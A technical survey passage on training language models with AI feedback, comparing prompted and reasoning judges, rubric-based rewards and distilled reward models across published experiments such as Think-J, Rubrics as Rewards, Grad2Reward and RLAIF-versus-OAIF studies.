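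The same test works on a prompted judge, without any training beforehand. But it can mislead. Lee and colleagues trained two reward models on labels that differed only in how they had prompted the judge. One reward model agreed with held-out human preferences 77.9% of the time and the other 74.2%, yet raters preferred the policy trained with the less accurate one in 59% of comparisons. The judge's own agreement with human preferences was higher with the prompt that led to the preferred policy, at 78.0% compared with 76.1%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have people evaluate the result.

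Reusing a frozen reward model makes training runs easier to compare. If developers change the learning rate, for instance, they know the reward has stayed the same, and they don't have to pay for the labels again. They can't be sure a judge that runs on another company's servers will stay the same. Lee and colleagues caution that others may be unable to reproduce their results exactly, because the PaLM 2 models available through Google Cloud can change. Developers can avoid that problem by using a judge whose weights they hold.

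A reward model may also transfer poorly to a new policy. Bai and colleagues generated the labelled pairs with the same model they used to start reinforcement learning. They expected the preference model to work best on responses similar to those in its training data, and they expected the policy to produce such responses at least early in training. Developers who start from a different model may therefore need to generate and label new pairs.

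## Judges that reason and judges that follow rubrics

Developers have two options besides using a judge with a short prompt or a reward model that outputs only a number. They can train the judge to reason before it gives a verdict, or they can give it a rubric and compute the reward from its answers on each criterion. In both cases, a language model still reads every response while the policy trains. Developers hope its verdicts will be better than those of an off-the-shelf model asked for a score from 1 to 10.

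In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, argue for reward models that generate text over those that output only a number, which they call scalar reward models. A scalar reward model gives a response the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. A generative reward model, or reasoning judge, can reason differently each time, and developers can combine the verdicts.

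*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, emphasizes what a judge can check by reasoning. In its example, a user asks for 9.01, 9.9 and 9.11 in descending order. One response gives only the correct order, while the other is a complete sentence that puts 9.11 ahead of 9.9. A judge that relies on presentation prefers the full sentence, but one that compares the numbers first will notice the mistake.

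Researchers were already training such models in 2024. Ankner and colleagues built one that writes a critique and then gives a score, and Mahan and colleagues used DPO to train generative reward models. In 2025 the DeepSeek group and others turned to reinforcement learning, which had just produced strong results in mathematics. *RM-R1*, also from 2025, likewise treats reward modelling as a form of reasoning.

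### Training a judge on known verdicts

A program can easily check a judge's verdict on two essays against a record of which one people preferred. A preference dataset therefore serves as an answer key for the judge, even when the policy's own task has none.

In Think-J's reinforcement learning, the judge reads a prompt and two responses, writes its reasoning, and names the better response. The reward is 1 if its choice matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, minus 0.5 if the output has the wrong format. The judge also rates how much better the response is, from 1 to 3. Another term in the reward depends on the gap between this rating and the labelled strength of the preference. Huang and colleagues kept the scale short because the judge tended to give extreme scores.

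Liu and colleagues' judge can handle any number of responses. It gives each one a score from 1 to 10, and the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}\;\;\,1 & \text{if the response labelled best gets the highest score,}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Both groups trained their judges with GRPO. Suppose a judge makes eight attempts at the same pair and gets six right. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about 0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so training makes the tokens in the correct attempts, including the reasoning, more likely. The advantages are the same whether a wrong verdict earns 0 or −1.

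The judge first has to learn the basics of reasoning about a pair of responses. Huang and colleagues selected 707 varied examples on which judge models had failed at least once in three tries, and had DeepSeek-R1 write the reasoning. Liu and colleagues sampled critiques from an existing model and kept those that led to the correct verdict, leaving out questions that the model always got right. For hard questions, they also tried telling the model in the prompt which response was best. The resulting critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, presumably because the model no longer had to work out which response was best.

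Rewarding only the verdict has a similar weakness. A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, and every lucky guess reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to reward the reasoning as well. Their judge, built at Amazon, writes out a discussion among three imaginary evaluators. In one example, five shirts take four hours to dry in the sun, and a user asks how long 20 shirts would take. Both responses give 16 hours. One evaluator prefers the clearer response. Another points out that shirts dry side by side, so both answers are wrong. The first evaluator becomes less confident but keeps its choice, and the final verdict is a tie. The reward depends partly on whether the evaluators change their positions for good reasons, and it includes a heavy penalty when the discussion turns a correct majority into a wrong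 verdict.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a judge habits that its instructions don't mention. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) at Meta turned prompts with and without checkable answers into judging tasks with known verdicts, and trained judges on them. The judges learned to set out criteria, compare responses with reference answers they wrote themselves, and recheck whether the responses were correct. Liu and colleagues encouraged one such habit directly by having the judge write principles suited to each question before its critiques. Without the principles, the judge's average accuracy on four judging benchmarks fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

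### Reasoning judges and scalar reward models compared

Think-J directly compares a reasoning judge with a scalar reward model. Huang and colleagues trained both from the same starting models and on the same human preferences, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 datasets. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Scorer | Llama 3 8B, HH-RLHF | Llama 3 8B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5 7B, HH-RLHF | Qwen2.5 7B, HelpSteer2 |
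|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no reasoning | 68.8 | 68.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Prompted judge, with reasoning | 58.8 | 58.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Scalar reward model | 79.7 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
| Trained reasoning judge | 81.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | 85.3 |

Reasoning did not help the untrained judges. When Huang and colleagues asked them to reason, Llama lost ten points and Qwen gained 0.1. After training, the reasoning judge won all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 8 points. These leads are slightly inflated, because Huang and colleagues trained their judge in two ways and report the better result. Surprisingly, on RewardBench's reasoning questions, the scalar model trained from Llama on HelpSteer2 beat the reasoning judge, 91.8% to 77.8%. With Qwen, the reasoning judge won, 80.4% to 61.4%.

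Liu and colleagues also found a small average lead but large differences on individual benchmarks. Starting from Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, their reasoning judge averaged 69.9% and their scalar model 68.6%. The scalar model did better on a benchmark built from questions with checkable answers (66.7% to 59.8%) and much worse on another, RMB (57.9% to 69.0%). A developer's choice between the two may therefore depend on the tasks in the training data.

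Voting can also improve a reasoning judge's results. Liu and colleagues sampled up to 32 judgments of the same responses, each with its own principles, and added up the scores. This raised the average to 71.0%. A single sampled judgment averaged 67.9%, but the fairer comparison is with the judge's most likely output, which a developer would use without voting and which averaged 69.9%. Voting also makes ties rarer. Four scores between 1 and 10 can add up to anything from 4 to 40, so a response scored 7, 7, 7 and 8 ranks just below one scored 7, 7, 8 and 8.

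Liu and colleagues got the best result, 72.8%, by training a scalar model to recognize sound critiques and then counting only the better half of the 32 votes. The combined system still scored below the plain scalar model on questions with checkable answers, and it needs 32 written judgments for each set of responses.

Results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Qian and colleagues retested several published judges on JudgeBench, a set of 620 difficult pairs. DeepSeek's judge chose correctly 56.5% of the time, not far above chance. The 32-billion-parameter version of Think-J scored 63.7%, compared with 90.5% on RewardBench. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model not trained to judge, beat both with 67.1%. Qian and colleagues' own judge scored 74.5%, or 68.0% when it had to choose correctly with the two responses in both orders. Part of its lead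 may come from its newer starting model, Qwen3 14B.

All of these figures measure agreement with labels, and the judges might rank differently if they were compared by the policies trained against them. The figures are also weak evidence of how companies train the models they release, because the companies may never have used their published judges to reward a commercial model. Liu and colleagues, at DeepSeek, list using their judge to train a policy as future work.

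### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric breaks one hard judgment into several easier ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, at Scale AI, wrote a separate rubric for every prompt and asked a judge whether each response met each criterion. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the judge says yes and 0 when it says no, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

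Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

One of their prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood). The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The table uses four criteria from their rubric, with their weights for essential (1.0), important (0.7) and optional (0.3) criteria. The two responses are invented. Response 1 calculates the full amount and prescribes all of it, while response 2 gives the safe dose and explains it without showing the calculation.

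| Criterion | Weight | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the patient's values indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | 1.3 / 3.0 = 0.43 | 1.7 / 3.0 = 0.57 |

Without weights, both responses would score 0.5 and GRPO would treat them equally. The weights give the safer response a higher score, though the gap is smaller than a doctor would want. They can also create ties. A response that only recommends the right dose earns 1.0 out of 3.0, the same as one that explains partial correction and mentions the severity but never gives a dose. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights can be brittle and hard to tune.

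They got their strongest results overall by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, instead of computing the weighted sum. This leaves the weighing to the judge and is close to d-RLAIF with a prompt written for each question.

Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, guided by reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses to each question, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The main baseline was the same judge without a rubric. In relative terms, the best rubric method beat it by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

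A second experiment, with 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out for testing, helps separate the value of the rubric from the value of the reference answer. The policy trained with the plain judge scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on the reference answer gave 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from human-written rubrics. The rubric and the reference answer each added about eight points alone and 12 together, so the information they provide must partly overlap.

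The choice of model to write the rubrics had a modest effect. When no reference answer was available, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics by Qwen2.5 7B, a model no larger than the policy, led to 31.9%. The specificity of the rubrics mattered more. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the labels for each criterion's importance instead raised it to 38.8%. These labels may therefore contribute little, at least when a judge makes the final assessment.

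HealthBench favours this method somewhat, since it also grades responses against rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o mini both provided the training rewards and graded the trained policies, so it could have missed the same faults twice. These problems are less likely to explain the improvement on multiple-choice questions, but that improvement is much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues criticize distilled reward models for learning superficial features like length, but they did not train a policy with one. Their experiments show only that a rubric improves a prompted judge.

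This improvement may be enough for developers who want to use a small judge. In a test with judges of several sizes, policies trained without rubrics scored between 22.0% and 25.4%, and those trained with rubrics scored between 25.0% and 27.9%. The gain was largest with the smallest judge. Rubrics can also help where the final answer is checkable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes rubrics that penalize spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

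### Better judging and better training

After choosing a rubric, developers must decide how the judge should apply it. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Gunjal and colleagues' questions with two small policies and two judges, Qwen2.5 3B and the stronger GPT-OSS 20B. They evaluated the trained policies, the accuracy of the verdicts, and how often the judge gave identical rewards to different responses.

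They counted ties in two ways. The first measure is the share of response pairs with equal rewards. If six of eight responses to a question earn 0.8, one earns 0.6 and one earns 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, or 53.6%. GRPO can still learn from this group, mostly by making the worst response less likely, but it gives the six tied responses the same advantage of about 0.47. The second measure counts only groups in which all eight rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing.

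The table shows the results when one of the policies, Qwen3 1.7B, trained on medical questions with yes-or-no verdicts. The last column is the trained policy's HealthBench score, from 0 to 1, as graded by a larger model.

| Judge | How it applied the rubric | Tied pairs | Groups with equal rewards | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Critique, then verdict | 38.0% | 8.4% | 0.260 |
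| Qwen2.5 3B | Verdict only | 44.5% | 12.6% | 0.254 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Verdict, then critique | 45.5% | 14.2% | 0.261 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | All criteria in one query | 41.4% | 10.4% | 0.252 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Critique, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Verdict, then critique | 36.2% | 8.4% | 0.261 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | All criteria in one query | 35.9% | 6.9% | 0.256 |

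The tie rate was a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performed here. When GPT-OSS 20B gave its verdict without a critique, more than a third of the groups were tied and gave the policy nothing to learn from, but the policy did as well as any other. Most of the differences in scores are small enough to be due to chance, and the tie rates come from the first 80 steps of a single run. Still, if ties were as harmful as GRPO's arithmetic implies, this policy should have scored lower than the others.

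Checking all the criteria in one query saves compute but usually gave worse results. Across all settings, accuracy fell in seven of eight cases, and the policy's average score was lower in 10 of 16 comparisons. With Qwen2.5 3B as the judge and Qwen3 1.7B training on science questions, the share of tied pairs rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the policy's score on held-out questions fell from 0.516 to 0.494. The small judge answered yes more often when it was given all the criteria together, especially for those early in the list. GPT-OSS 20B handled the combined query much better.

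In this case, worse judging went with worse training. Having the judge give its verdict before its critique most often led to the best policy, and this order was also the most accurate of the three in five of eight settings. The result fits what happened to Llama 3 8B in the Think-J experiments. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a weak judge writes a mistaken critique and then sticks to it. The result seems to count against reasoning judges, but neither of the judges they tested had gone through the kind of training that made reasoning useful in Think-J.

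With GPT-OSS 20B, rating each criterion from 0 to 10 was less accurate than giving yes-or-no verdicts in all four settings, but it produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because only a rating can be partly right. Ratings were also more stable when Zhang and colleagues asked the judge the same question again, which may matter as much as accuracy for training a policy.

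A stronger judge didn't reliably help either. When judges gave a yes-or-no verdict after a critique, replacing Qwen2.5 3B with GPT-OSS 20B raised the weaker policy's score on all four tests, by between 0.012 and 0.032. The stronger policy's scores changed by between −0.001 and 0.008. Developers can use accuracy to rule out a bad judge, but these experiments provide little evidence that a slightly more accurate judge will train a better policy.

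### Rewards for individual words

GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage, however carefully the judge applies a rubric. Process reward models score each step of a solution, but Yang and colleagues report that they need a lot of labelling, whether people annotate the steps or a program estimates their value from many attempts to finish the solution. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gets a finer reward from the judge's verdict without extra labels. It comes from a group that overlaps with the one behind the study of judging protocols.

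A judge represents each token of the response as a list of numbers, called an embedding. For a criterion that the judge says is met, Grad2Reward computes how the log-probability of that verdict $z$ would change with small changes to each embedding $e_t$, and takes the inner product with the embedding itself:

$$b_t=\big(\nabla_{e_t}\log p_{\text{judge}}(z\mid x,y,c)\big)^{\top}e_t.$$

To a first approximation, $b_t$ is the contribution of token $t$ to the verdict, compared with an embedding of zeros. A softmax turns these values into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token receives its share of the criterion's weight. For a three-token response with contributions of 2, 1 and 0, a softmax with a temperature of 1 gives shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

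The method then credits each token with its own reward plus the rewards of all later tokens, because an early choice affects what follows. For a criterion with a weight of 1, the three tokens would get 1, 0.33 and 0.09, and GRPO would compare these values with those of every other token in the group. When all the weights are positive, this credit can only fall as a response goes on, which favours early tokens even if the judge attached no special importance to them.

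Grad2Reward shows which parts of a response led the judge to answer yes to a criterion, but not what led it to answer no, because an unmet criterion produces no reward to distribute. If one false sentence lowers an answer's score, the method can locate that sentence only when the rubric includes a criterion with negative weight, such as "contains false information", and the judge finds that it applies.

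Zhang and colleagues used a frozen copy of the untrained policy as the judge. On HealthBench, as graded by a stronger model, Qwen2.5 1.5B improved from 32.2 to 39.5 with ordinary rubric rewards and to 44.5 with Grad2Reward. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 45.5 to 47.8 with ordinary rubric rewards and to 51.1 with Grad2Reward. Grad2Reward matched the ordinary method in little more than half as many training steps, and it beat ordinary rubric rewards in all 24 combinations of model, test and grader. RuscaRL, which also uses the rubric to guide what the policy tries, did better than Grad2Reward in four of them.

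Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made little difference. The HealthBench score rose only from 44.5 to 45.9, and scores on the other three tests changed by less than a point. This suggests that, for a small policy, using more of the information in each verdict can help more than using a better judge. But developers need the judge's weights to compute the gradients, so they can't use a judge that is available only through another company's servers.

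## Which design trains the better model

The most direct way to compare the two designs is to train two policies that differ only in whether the reward comes from the judge or from a reward model trained on its labels. Published experiments come close, but most also change the size of the scorer, the training algorithm or the way the judge gives its verdict. When both designs used the same small model as the judge, human raters moderately preferred the policy trained directly on the judge's scores. This advantage shrank or reversed when the reward model was trained on labels from a much larger judge than the one queried during training.

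### The same small judge in both designs

Lee and colleagues ran the best-matched comparison, on summaries of Reddit posts. The policy, the judge and the reward model were all versions of PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the three PaLM 2 models, and both policies trained with REINFORCE. One policy got its rewards from a reward model trained on the judge's labels, and the other got them directly from the judge (d-RLAIF). In side-by-side comparisons, raters preferred the d-RLAIF summaries 60% of the time, a statistically significant difference. Against the starting model, d-RLAIF won 74% of comparisons and the policy with the reward model won 68%.

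Part of this gap may be due to length, because raters tend to prefer longer summaries. Lee and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the raters' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. The win rate in the direct comparison fell from 60% to 56%, and those against the starting model fell to 65% and 59%. They consider this correction imperfect, since it assumes the regression has captured how length affects preferences.

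The three corrected figures fit together well. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a win rate $p$ corresponds to a quality gap of

$$g(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

and the gaps add up. The gaps over the starting model are $g(0.65)\approx 0.62$ and $g(0.59)\approx 0.36$. The difference of 0.26 implies that d-RLAIF should win 56% of direct comparisons, which matches the corrected result. The uncorrected figures imply 57%, slightly below the 60% that Lee and colleagues measured.

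However, part of d-RLAIF's advantage may come from the judge scoring single summaries instead of comparing pairs. PaLM 2 XS was poor at comparing summaries, and Lee and colleagues did not report how often its scores agreed with human preferences.

He and colleagues measured both abilities in other small models. On summaries, scoring matched human preferences more often than comparing did, by 0.2 points for Llama 3 8B, 1.6 for Qwen2 7B, 5.3 for Mistral 7B and 7.5 for Gemma 2 9B, so the effect in PaLM 2 XS could be negligible or large. These gaps probably overstate the problem for Lee and colleagues' labels, because He and colleagues averaged the accuracies from the two response orders, which counted position bias fully against comparing. Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders before choosing a winner, which removes some of that bias.

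How Lee and colleagues chose the final policies also limits the result. From each training run, they took four checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) with high rewards, asked a language model to compare the checkpoints' summaries with the starting model's, and read a dozen examples themselves. Because they compared good checkpoints from each run, the result doesn't show which design would do better if training continued.

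"RLAIF vs. RLHF" does not repeat the matched comparison on dialogue. On that task, the policy trained by d-RLAIF with the small judge beat the starting model 66% of the time, and a policy whose reward model was trained on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model beat it 63% of the time. Raters did not compare the two policies directly, so the three-point difference is weak evidence for either design.

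### A large judge against a smaller reward model

Guo and colleagues found a much larger advantage for asking the judge. Human raters chose the best of four summaries, each from a different policy. They preferred online DPO with the largest PaLM 2 model as judge (OAIF) in 58% of cases, offline DPO in 7%, reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on human labels (RLHF) in 6%, and RLAIF in 3%. The remaining 26% were ties.

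A four-way vote exaggerates differences, since a policy that came a close second every time would win 0%. Pairwise comparisons give a better idea of the gap, and OAIF won 82.4% of its comparisons with RLAIF when Google's Gemini Pro was the automatic rater. OAIF's summaries were also noticeably longer. But when Guo and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, human raters still gave OAIF's higher quality scores than the other policies', so length doesn't explain the whole advantage.

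OAIF's policy also did much better than offline DPO in direct comparisons. Human raters preferred it for 63.7% of summaries and offline DPO for 7.7%, with ties making up the rest. The figures were 58.6% and 20.2% for helpfulness, and 60.3% and 3.8% for harmlessness. These results provide little evidence about reward models, because neither policy used one. The comparison also changed both the labeller and the age of the responses, since offline DPO learned from human labels on a fixed set of responses.

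OAIF also differed from RLAIF in two ways. OAIF used DPO and queried the judge, while RLAIF used reinforcement learning and a reward model. To separate the effects of these differences, Guo and colleagues trained a third policy with online DPO, but had RLAIF's reward model choose the better response in each pair. This policy beat RLAIF, which suggests that online DPO was the better algorithm in their setup. But it won less than 30% of comparisons with OAIF when Gemini Pro was the judge.

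The Bradley–Terry model gives a rough idea of how much each change contributed. OAIF's win rate of 82.4% against RLAIF corresponds to a gap of 1.54, and its win rate of over 70% against the third policy to a gap of more than 0.85. Replacing the reward model with the judge would then account for at least 55% of the total advantage, and the algorithm for the rest. However, the gaps don't add up exactly in these data, so the judge's share can only be estimated as about half or more.

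Guo and colleagues conclude that language models give better online feedback than reward models. They argue that OAIF and RLAIF used feedback of the same quality because the same judge supplied it. But RLAIF's policy received scores from a reward model that had learned from the judge. This reward model was probably built on PaLM 2 XS, since Guo and colleagues followed Lee and colleagues' training procedure. So RLAIF's scorer was probably much smaller than the judge, as well as distilled from it, and a reward model as large as the judge might have done much better. Staleness, the cause Guo and colleagues had in mind, may also have hurt RLAIF, but their comparison can't separate its effect from that of size.

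### A small judge against a reward model taught by a large one

Guo and colleagues also repeated OAIF with smaller judges. The table gives the resulting policies' win rates on summaries, as judged by Gemini Pro. In every comparison, RLAIF's reward model was trained on labels from the largest PaLM 2 model.

| Judge used in OAIF | Against the starting model | Against RLAIF | Against RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
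| PaLM 2 XS | 82.3% | 41.3% | 50.4% |
| PaLM 2 S | 86.9% | 52.5% | 63.9% |
| PaLM 2 L | 95.2% | 82.4% | 87.5% |

With the smallest judge, OAIF lost to RLAIF. If RLAIF's reward model was built on PaLM 2 XS, both policies learned from scorers of similar size, and the reward model, which had learned from a larger judge, gave the better result. With the middle-sized judge, OAIF only roughly matched RLAIF. OAIF probably had the better algorithm, so with the smallest judge it might have lost by more if both policies had trained with online DPO.

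This result matters most to developers who can't afford to query a large judge throughout training. They must choose between querying a small judge and training a small reward model on a large judge's labels, and here the reward model was the better choice.

The table also shows that size alone could explain the whole loss from replacing the largest judge with the reward model in the control experiment. That loss was more than 0.85 in Bradley–Terry terms, but the exact figure is unknown because Guo and colleagues gave only an upper limit for the win rate. Moving from the smallest judge to the largest widened the Bradley–Terry gap by 1.5 to 2.1, depending on the opponent.

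Judge size also mattered for larger policies. When Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2 S for helpfulness, it beat its starting point in 77.4% of comparisons after training with the smallest judge and 92.2% after training with the largest. The judge's own training can matter too. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, published in 2025, researchers sampled 16 responses to each prompt and had a judge compare them in a knockout tournament to select pairs for DPO. On AlignBench, a test of Chinese-language assistants, the policy did better when the judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained for the task than when it was GPT-4o. The experiment did not include a distilled reward model.

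Lee and colleagues' results are more favorable to small judges. Their d-RLAIF policy, with PaLM 2 XS as the judge, beat the starting model 74% of the time, while the policy whose reward model was trained on PaLM 2 L's labels beat it 71% of the time. After correction for length, the figures were 65% and 59%. Raters did not compare the two policies directly, but the small judge seems to have done at least as well as the reward model trained on the large one's labels.

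The two studies may disagree because the judge gave a different kind of verdict in each. PaLM 2 XS scored single summaries in d-RLAIF but compared pairs in OAIF, where its position bias could do more damage. OAIF averages the judge's preferences over both orders, but it trains on a near-tie as strongly as on a clear preference, which a reward model trained on soft labels does not do. Neither group tested this explanation, and the studies also used different raters and training algorithms.

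### How much depends on the training algorithm

Experiments by He and colleagues show why a comparison between designs should use the same algorithm for both. They trained Qwen2 7B with feedback from Qwen2 72B, which either compared two responses or scored each one. Their algorithm, Direct Advantage Regression (DAR), uses the scores to train the policy to imitate its better responses.

For each prompt, DAR samples several responses, subtracts their average score from each score, and normalizes the result to get an advantage $A$. It then fine-tunes the policy on the responses, giving response $y$ the weight

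$$w(y)=\min\!\big(w_{\max},\,e^{s(y)}\big),\qquad s(y)=\frac{A-\alpha\,\log\!\big(\pi_t(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the current policy. The logarithm lowers the weight of responses that have become much more likely than under the reference model. The advantage raises the weight of responses that scored above average. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how close the policy stays to the reference model and to its own previous version, and $w_{\max}$ prevents a single response from dominating an update.

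The table shows how often each policy's responses beat those of the reference model, according to GPT-4 Turbo. PPO and RLOO are reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, while RLOO uses the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt as its baseline. Best-of-N fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring response. Each figure is the average of three runs.

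| Algorithm | Judge's verdict | Summaries | Average summary length, in characters | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Comparison | 78.5% | 207 | 89.8% | 83.6% |
| PPO | Score | 65.9% | 146 | 72.9% | 82.2% |
| RLOO | Score | 80.2% | 162 | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Best-of-N | Score | 98.1% | 409 | 88.3% | 84.4% |
| DAR | Score | 98.3% | 250 | 92.7% | 85.8% |

With the same judge giving the same kind of score, the win rate on summaries ranged from 65.9% to 98.3% depending on the algorithm. That gap is larger than most of the reported differences between a judge and a reward model. Online DPO and RLOO finished within two points of each other on every task, although Online DPO learned from comparisons and RLOO from scores. With a judge as large as Qwen2 72B, the choice between comparisons and scores may matter little to the final policy.

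Length is again a problem, because the two policies that won about 98% of comparisons wrote the longest summaries and the least successful one wrote the shortest. But on helpfulness, DAR did best even though its responses were little more than half as long as online DPO's (362 characters compared with 654), so GPT-4 Turbo wasn't simply rewarding length.

DAR may use little of the extra information that scores contain. In DAR's tuning experiments, the best settings were $\alpha+\beta=0.05$ and a maximum weight of 20. For responses that are about equally likely under the current policy and the reference model, an advantage of 0.15 already gives a weight of $e^{3}\approx 20$, the maximum. An advantage of 2 gives the same weight, and an advantage of −0.15 gives about 0.05. With these settings, DAR mostly imitates the responses that score above average and ignores the rest.

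None of these policies learned from a distilled reward model. In another experiment, He and colleagues used DAR with a reward model, but that model had learned from human preferences, and the starting policy, prompts and test were also different. We therefore can't tell from the two sets of results whether a judge or a reward model is better.

### Comparisons in creative writing and code

*Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge with a reward model on a narrow task, writing Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival. The researchers, from Beihang University and Baidu, trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO using each.

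Several prompted models labeled pairs of greetings for the reward model. One listed a greeting's strengths, another listed its weaknesses, a third reached a verdict, and a fourth checked the reasoning. The researchers used 80% of the resulting 7,896 pairs for training. In the other design, a single model judged each greeting as good (1) or bad (0). To improve this judge's instructions, the researchers tested it on subtly bad greetings written by a second model and on greetings whose quality they already knew. They revised the instructions when it misjudged one.

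The table gives the share of greetings that human evaluators considered acceptable. Some policies went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Common occasions | Less common occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Fine-tuned only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Judge, no fine-tuning | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Reward model, no fine-tuning | Training did not converge | Training did not converge |
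| Fine-tuned, then judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuned, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the judge gives better results. It produced the best policy overall, and its lead was clearer when evaluators rated separate qualities from 1 to 3. For creativity, the policy trained with the judge alone averaged 2.65, compared with 2.42 for the fine-tuned policy trained with the reward model. But when both started from the fine-tuned policy, the reward model did better, by 1.6 points on common occasions and 1.0 on less common ones.

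These last differences are small enough to be due to chance. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that evaluators rated about 500 greetings per policy on each type of occasion. In that case, the standard error of the 1.6-point difference is about 1.5 points. The failure of the reward model without fine-tuning is more striking, but it could come from the settings of that run.

The arithmetic of GRPO may explain why the judge did worse after fine-tuning. By the judge's standard, 56.0% of the original model's greetings for common occasions were good, compared with 92.6% of the fine-tuned model's. If the policy writes eight greetings per prompt, each with the same independent chance of passing, the judge would give all eight the same mark about 1% of the time before fine-tuning and 54% of the time after it. The policy learns nothing from such ties, which a reward model would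 rarely produce. Wei and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The experiment doesn't isolate distillation either, because the reward model was trained on labels from a group of models, not from the judge it was compared with. On 2,000 greetings with known labels, the group was right 87.6% of the time and the judge 85.5%. The judge was also lenient. It passed 97.7% of the good greetings, but its overall accuracy implies that it also passed about 27% of the bad ones.

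The reward model had a clearer advantage in Han and colleagues' TraceLift experiments, in which Qwen2.5 7B learned to write reasoning that helps a frozen model solve coding problems. The frozen model solved 54.9% of test problems when a trained reward model rated the quality of the reasoning during training, and 51.5% when a prompted Qwen2.5 7B judge rated it. Training without any quality score led to 52.3%, slightly better than with the judge.

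The two scorers were not evenly matched, though. The reward model had learned from a judge that could see the correct answers, while the prompted judge was a small general-purpose model that had not been trained for scoring and gave nearly every piece of reasoning the top score. The experiment also doesn't show what the policy would have learned if the labelling judge had scored it directly.

When Han and colleagues simply added the reward model's quality score to the reward for success, without considering whether the reasoning helped the frozen model, the result fell to 51.5%, the same as with the prompted judge. How developers combine a score with the rest of the reward can therefore matter as much as which scorer they choose.

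### The experiment that would settle the question

The table lists the experiments that trained policies with both designs. The sizes of Guo and colleagues' reward models follow from the training procedure they adopted.

| Experiment | Judge queried during training | Reward model | Optimizer | Evaluator | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 XS, labels from PaLM 2 XS | REINFORCE | People | Judge, 60% (56% after length correction) |
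| Guo and colleagues, four-way comparison | PaLM 2 L | Probably PaLM 2 XS, labels from PaLM 2 L | Online DPO for the judge, reinforcement learning for the reward model | People | Judge, 58% to 3% |
| Guo and colleagues, same optimizer | PaLM 2 L | Probably PaLM 2 XS, labels from PaLM 2 L | Online DPO | Gemini Pro | Judge, over 70% |
| Guo and colleagues, small judge | PaLM 2 XS | Probably PaLM 2 XS, labels from PaLM 2 L | Online DPO for the judge, reinforcement learning for the reward model | Gemini Pro | Reward model; the judge's policy won 41.3% |
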